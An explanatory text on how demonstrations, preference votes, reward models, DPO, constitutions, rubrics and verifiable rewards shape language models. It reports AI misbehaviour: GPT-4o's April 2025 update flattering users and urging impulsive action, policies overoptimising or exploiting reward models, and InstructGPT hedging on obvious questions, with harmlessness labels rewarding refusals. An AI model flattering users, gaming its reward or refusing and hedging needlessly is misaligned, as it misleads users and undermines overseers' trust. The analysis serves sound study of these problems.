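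Language models usually recover to some extent, since pretraining covers many more situations than the demonstrations do. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation although none of its 1,000 examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 dialogues improved it considerably. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike any of its fine-tuning examples. It failed on 20 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent of a general sample of 50, but these samples are too small to establish a difference. Maia's accuracy declined on players unlike those it was trained on. The model trained on players rated around 1900 matched 52.9 per cent of such players' moves, but only 46 per cent of the moves of players rated around 1100. These results show outputs that are lower in quality or less like those of the people being imitated, but not necessarily harder to understand.

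A model can make moves similar to a person's for different reasons. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside Maia-2 when it imitates a weak player. They selected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at a low skill setting and finds the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal state detected 172 chess concepts, including threats to particular pieces, with about 96 per cent accuracy on average. The accuracy was nearly the same at every skill setting.

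The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves in new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Because this retraining used the best moves as targets, the layer may have learned something new. But strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concepts, without retraining Maia-2, also raised the share to 42.7 per cent. It would therefore often be wrong to explain a blunder by saying that Maia-2 had failed to detect the threat, though that might be the right explanation for the person it was imitating.

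*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when it imitates stronger players, and compares this with the finding that human experts plan further ahead. This is some evidence of similarity between the model and human players, but relying on deeper layers is not the same as planning further ahead.

### When the demonstrator is another model

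The cross-entropy loss does not require a human demonstrator. If another model writes the answers, its distribution $\pi_T$ replaces $\pi_H$, and training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \parallel \pi_\theta)$. The new model learns to cover the range of the other model's answers and to copy its errors and style.

Monroe and colleagues used supervised training to teach two networks of the same design to imitate chess moves. Maia-3 trained on human moves, and the other network trained on moves that Leela had chosen, with the help of search, in games against itself. Only Maia-3 learned to play like people. The other network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger than an earlier type of network did, and Leela teams with such networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

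Language models also learn from demonstrations written by other models, so human influence may reach the new model only indirectly. Chen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on "ground truth" answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In another version, each model wrote its own demonstrations and a program kept only the correct ones. They describe this second method as a typical first step when human answers are unavailable. They found that both versions made models lose more of their other skills than reinforcement learning did.

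Models can also write the prompts. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 example prompts and had a base model generate 100 million more, a task earlier projects had given to people. If a model also writes the answers and a program checks them, people neither write nor read the new demonstrations. Their only new contributions are the example prompts, the instructions for generating more, and the rules the program uses to check answers.

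## Learning from human preferences

A model fitted to demonstrations will repeat a misconception about as often as its demonstrators do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason to train on preferences as well. By comparing two answers, people can make the better one more common without writing either. Their votes and a setting the developer chooses determine how much more common it becomes.

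### From comparisons to a reward model

Training on preferences usually starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one or ranks them all. To turn these choices into a reward, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

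$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each gets half the votes. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the votes. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first answer, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

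Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. In LLaMA 7B, as Liu and colleagues explain, that layer would receive 4,096 numbers that represent the prompt and the answer together. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.127 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.127 if it trails by 2, so the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong have the most effect on it.

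Because the loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose the zero point when they trained InstructGPT. They shifted the rewards so that their contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

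The formula also assumes that all answers lie on one scale. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the formula implies that 69 per cent prefer A to C, but the preferences of real groups may not follow this pattern.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The developer next trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation, the objective is

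$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues set out a standard derivation of the policy that maximises it. They define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

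where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

If this expression replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference model cancels out and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

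For any two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels and the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

The reference model's probabilities come from pretraining and demonstrations, and the reward comes from human comparisons. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of zero, no finite reward can make the best policy produce it.

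### The same votes with different outputs

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and 60 per cent of people prefer the first. The reward gap is $\ln 1.5$, so the second factor in the odds is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table also includes a reference model that writes the first answer only 10 per cent of the time.

| $\beta$ | Factor from the votes | Share of the first answer, starting from 50% | Share of the first answer, starting from 10% |
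|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with $\beta = 1$ makes it reproduce the split among the voters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same votes lead it to give the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time. Both values fall within the range of 0.05 to 5 that Rafailov and colleagues tried in a single experiment. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the scale of the rewards matters too.

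The setting of $\beta$ also determines how much one person's vote counts. When $\beta$ is small, one vote can greatly change the first answer's share if the contest is close, but hardly changes it if the contest is lopsided. Suppose six of ten voters prefer the first answer. If one of the six changes sides, the vote is tied and the model gives each answer half the time. This lowers the first answer's share by 10 percentage points when $\beta = 1$, and by 48 points when $\beta = 0.1$. In the earlier example of a seven-to-three vote, one of the seven changing sides would also lower the first answer's share by 10 points at $\beta = 1$, but by less than 2 points at $\beta = 0.1$.

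These calculations describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. A developer may stop training early, and the reward model's estimate of the gap may be wrong. The calculations still show why the votes alone are not enough to predict what a model will write.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that developers could use the formula for the best policy to avoid training a separate reward model. The rearranged formula above expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, and in that gap the term $\beta\log Z$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt, cancels. Substituting the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, for the best policy turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

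$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w - \beta\log\rho_l\big)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the preferred answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the other answer. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the other one less probable. Updates are larger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the other answer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

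DPO has the same optimum as the two-stage method. In the 60/40 example, the average loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the logarithm of the odds equals $\ln 1.5$, so the model again gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. This assumes that the dataset records the 60/40 split. If only one person compared the two answers, the dataset records only that person's choice, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the probabilities move apart, without reaching a minimum. The length of training and what the model learns from other pairs then limit how far the probabilities move. A separate reward model has the same problem, because its loss on that pair keeps falling as the two rewards move apart.

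Reward modelling and DPO differ in how much judgement people delegate. With a reward model, most training updates depend on the model's scores for new answers that nobody has read. When people supply the labels for DPO, every update uses a pair of answers that someone compared, but the policy can still generalise from those pairs in ways they didn't foresee.

In an experiment with film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given divergence. DPO gained more than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat summaries written by people about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results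 are weak evidence about the largest models.

The same work shows how much an automatic judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's only 47 per cent of the time when simply asked to choose the better summary, and 54 per cent when the instruction also mentioned conciseness. A developer relying on GPT-4 with the first instruction would have picked the method that people liked less.

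### InstructGPT

InstructGPT (2022) became the template for later work on learning from preferences. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

The pairs within a ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

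By the earlier measures, the demonstrations and the rankings were closer in information content than the number of pairs suggests. The 13,000 or so demonstrations averaged about 43 tokens each, or around 550,000 bits in total at 1 bit per token. The rankings contained between 150,000 and 610,000 bits if the contractors made no errors and declared no ties. Even so, the rankings changed the outputs well beyond what the demonstrations had achieved. Evaluators preferred the final model, with 175 billion parameters, 73 per cent of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, and 85 per cent of the time over the original GPT-3.

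Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. When Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by increasing $\beta$, two of the reading scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell substantially. Mixing in further training on the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning worked better.

Some of the contractors' influence had unwanted effects. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit of hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors apparently followed the instruction, and the reward model then rewarded hedging even on questions with obvious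 answers.

### Overoptimisation

A policy trained against a reward model can raise its score while the quality of its answers falls. Measuring this with people would require many new judgements at every stage of training, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. As they optimised policies against a proxy, they could check the gold score at any point.

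The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an unchanged model generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Best-of-$n$ sampling also moves the distribution of outputs away from the original, by a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. This is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted two curves:

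$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ for each method and proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, with the best-of-$n$ curve peaking at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. With the same constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gold score of 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data with at most 1,000 answers, then tested it at 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

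Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score considerably, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

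For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, $\beta$ controls how far a policy moves towards outputs the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't make those scores more accurate.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus an independent error, then selecting high proxy scores also selects errors that raise the score. When the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of an apparent gain is real. But this noise alone would never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers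 were usually better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have worsened it.

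Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people have made $M$ comparisons and the policy may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$ nats, the average gain in quality can't exceed

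$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The policy has no information about the quality of any others, so it can do no better than find the best suitable answer among those $2M$, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

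Collecting more of the same feedback therefore adds little. If $p$ is 1 and the divergence is not the limiting factor, 1,000 comparisons permit a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million permit at most 5.4, so a thousandfold increase in human work raises the limit by 38 per cent. The rule also suggests that developers should increase the permitted divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since allowing less leaves some of the feedback unused and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

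To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in the results, and fitted clearly better than rules in which gains grow in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. It also held when they added noise to the labels. The fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about similar answers, while real reward models depend on generalising between them.

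The gold standard in these experiments was always another model, so they measure how well a proxy reproduces a set of labels, but not whether the labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. For example, raters may choose an answer that only appears to meet their wishes. Gao and colleagues also suggest that collecting new comparisons during training would reduce overoptimisation, since a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on.

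### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when a developer adds a new source of human feedback. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

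OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

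A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid reply leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If its weight falls to 60 per cent and the scores stay the same, the candid reply trails by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both replies equally likely before training, this change in weight reduces the share of candid replies from 98 to 12 per cent.

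OpenAI also relied on human feedback to evaluate the new model before release. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. The company released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Since user approval had helped to shape the model, it was poor evidence that the model was sound.

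The episode is strong evidence that more human feedback does not always give people more of the influence they intended. The update drew on more human reactions than before, and it gave the users who pressed the feedback buttons more influence over the model. But it reduced the influence of the people who had written OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. The users did not necessarily get what they intended either. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a comforting reply is approving that reply, and may not want a model that agrees with everyone.

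OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new signal. Memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy for some users. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the policy overoptimised it. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. If so, who gives the feedback may matter as much as how much feedback there is.

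The GPT-4o episode does not show that less feedback would be better. The expert testers' doubts were human feedback too, and they were the best warning OpenAI had. More feedback helped when it measured what the developer wanted. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where more comparisons reliably helped, every label came from the same standard that defined success. In GPT-4o's case, some of the feedback measured something else.

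### Whose preferences count when raters disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons, so the data can't show which answers people disagreed about. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty either. It gives the same gap between the two answers' scores, $\ln 1.5$, whether every person is unsure and picks the first answer 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of people always prefer the first answer and 40 per cent always prefer the second.

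These two situations call for different behaviour. If everyone is unsure, giving the first answer 98 per cent of the time does little harm. But if there are two settled groups, the same policy gives the smaller group the answer it wants less than 2 per cent of the time. The reward model averages people's preferences, but with a small $\beta$, training then produces a policy that gives the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

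A vote also leaves out how much each person cares. Sixty people with a mild preference for a joke will outvote forty whom it insults. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that, for text that particularly affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to raters from that group. Someone would then have to decide which group a text affects and how much extra weight to give its members.

Sometimes no single scale can represent the raters' preferences. For example, if three equal-sized groups rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so a reward model would represent the raters as indifferent even though there is a clear majority on every pair.

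The outcome also depends on who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, which could have excluded people with different views. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. About 96 per cent of the data was in English.

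Two results suggest that the disagreement within this workforce was modest. A second set of contractors, who had not been screened, agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors did. The researchers also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6 per cent accuracy. But both sets of contractors came from the same hiring companies, so neither result shows much about how people outside that workforce would have judged.

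The preferences of researchers and customers mattered as well as those of the contractors. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards people in the company's networks. OpenAI also limited each customer to 200 prompts, which kept the heaviest users from dominating the data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have aligned the model with a specific group of people for a specific purpose, and say that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once.

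One proposal is to train models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI likewise conceded that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and said it would let them choose among several. In the 60/40 example, adapting the model would give both groups the answer they prefer. This works less well when an answer affects people other than the user. And if the developer adapts the model to each user's approval, the model may learn to flatter each one differently.

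## Rewards from written rules, AI judges and automatic tests

A preference vote settles one comparison between two answers, so a developer who wants new judgements needs people to keep voting. The developer can instead write down what makes an answer good, as a list of principles, a marking scheme or a program, and have a machine apply it to every answer. This delegates more judgement than a reward model fitted to votes, because nobody needs to compare answers. People can also read a written standard, whereas 100,000 votes are too many for anyone to take in. But no standard covers every case, so the judgements also depend heavily on how the machine handles cases the standard leaves open.

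### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, which often gave harmful answers to hostile prompts. The model answered a hostile prompt, criticised its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. In one example, the model first recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised this answer for invading the neighbour's privacy and rewrote it to advise against the hacking. The researchers collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

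In the second stage, a model compared answers in place of a person. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model judged them using one of 16 principles. One principle asked which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the judging model assigned to the two answers became the label. Training then followed the usual steps of fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. The reward model also learned from 135,296 comparisons in which people judged helpfulness directly.

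Bai and colleagues also decided how much each verdict should count. When the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose, it usually assigned its choice a probability close to 100 per cent. The researchers limited these labels to between 40 and 60 per cent, because the trained model otherwise gave more extreme answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 60 per cent implies a reward gap of 0.405, while a label of 99 per cent implies a gap of 4.6.

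Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. Some of this difference may come from a change in instructions. Anthropic had asked the workers who supplied the human labels simply to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded refusals to engage. It told the workers who evaluated the finished models to prefer an answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the AI judge identified harm better than people do.

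### What the author fixes and what the judge supplies

A constitution's author chooses its wording. By the earlier measure, the two lists of 16 principles contain roughly 1,000 bits if each principle has about 30 tokens. The judging model's training determines whatever the wording doesn't cover, such as what the wise and ethical person in one principle would say about euthanasia.

Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles in the constitution had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were, as scored by a reward model trained on human feedback. This suggests that the model already had a workable idea of harm and needed little more than an instruction to apply it. It doesn't show that a constitution with different values would have had the same result, because many of the principles resembled one another.

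The wording of the principles still mattered in places. With too much training, the models became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve, although they judged this only by reading examples. These edits were a form of human feedback, and each changed sentence affected every label that used it.

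Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles makes a model's training goals more transparent than tens of thousands of votes, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. They also warn that automating decisions may obscure how a system makes them, and their own results support this. The model's revised answers were generally less harmful even though its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and in large models omitting the critique made little difference. A reader who relied on the critiques to learn why an answer had changed would often have been misled.

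### Published constitutions

Anthropic's later constitutions are much fuller. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude models use the current version to write training conversations, produce answers in line with its values and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. The document contains some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026), but it relies mainly on explaining the reasons behind its principles. Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that the aim is for Claude to behave responsibly "given the situation it's in".

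An AI judge applying a ban on helping with biological weapons only has to decide whether a request falls under it, while a judge applying an instruction to behave responsibly has to work out what responsible behaviour is. Moving from rules to reasons therefore leaves more decisions to the model, but the model may cope better with situations that no rule anticipated. Anthropic believes that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to instil good values, but accepts that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document.

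Models have also helped to write the standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Earlier models can thus contribute to the text, generate training data from it and rank the answers. People led the writing and reviewed the result, and their earlier judgements also influence the new model through the earlier models. But people make new decisions at fewer points than in InstructGPT's training.

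OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a set of published guidelines. It already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A written standard can't limit a model's behavior unless training or testing gives it enough weight to overcome competing rewards.

### Rubrics

Whereas a constitution applies to every prompt, a rubric lists criteria for judging answers to a particular one. A judging model checks each criterion, and a program combines the results. A simple version takes the weighted average

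$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose a rubric for explaining why the sky is blue gives 3 points for describing scattering, 2 for explaining why the blue light comes from every direction, 3 for avoiding false claims and 1 for brevity. A complete but long answer scores 8/9, or 0.89. A short answer that leaves out the directions scores 7/9, or 0.78. If the rubric's author raises the weight of brevity from 1 to 4, the long answer scores 0.67 and the short one 0.83. The author has reversed the ranking by changing one number, even though the judge's findings on each criterion are the same.

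*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the stored one. Adding criteria lets people specify more of what they want. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. But a person or a model has to write each rubric, and a model usually has to interpret it.

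### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward usually comes from a stored answer or a software test. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), a paper on a software library for training, explains that developers may use a language model to check answers when correctness is hard to establish by these methods. The reward is then only as reliable as that model.

A machine-checked reward can still depend on many human decisions, as the data behind *DeepSeek-R1* shows. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, so the model practised only the kinds of mathematics that the program could check. The science questions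 had between four and eight options, so a random guess would earn full reward between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the time. Training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

DeepSeek also needed test cases for 7,655 problems from two programming-competition websites that do not publish their tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The researchers removed tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected those that caught incorrect solutions. The final tests were therefore chosen to catch mistakes in the available solutions, and a model trained hard to pass them might make different mistakes that they miss.

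### The group-relative update

DeepSeek trained its models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. If the model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

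Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. The total for the two correct attempts, 3.46, cancels the total for the six wrong ones.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
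|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore receives a larger boost than a common one. Doubling every reward has no effect, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier preference example, by contrast, it had the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The full objective also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. If $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

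$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the first term stops increasing once a correct attempt has become 20 per cent more probable.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not a person could read it. Readability affects the reward only if it helps the model reach the right answer. One of the two correct attempts might include a wrong turn that the model later abandons and a paragraph that switches between English and Chinese, and every token in both passages would get +1.73. If mixed-language paragraphs are equally common in correct and wrong attempts, the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out on average. If they are slightly more common in correct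 attempts, for whatever reason, training makes them more frequent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested what rewards of this kind could achieve with very little human guidance. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without demonstrations of reasoning. The developers suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model could discover, partly because people often leave out their checks and second thoughts. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between tags. The reward added two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for reasoning because it had found that policies exploit reward models during long training.

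The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, and rules scored all of the roughly 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent (71.0 per cent in the first version of the paper). Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's score. Part of the improvement came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt and both accuracy and length jumped.

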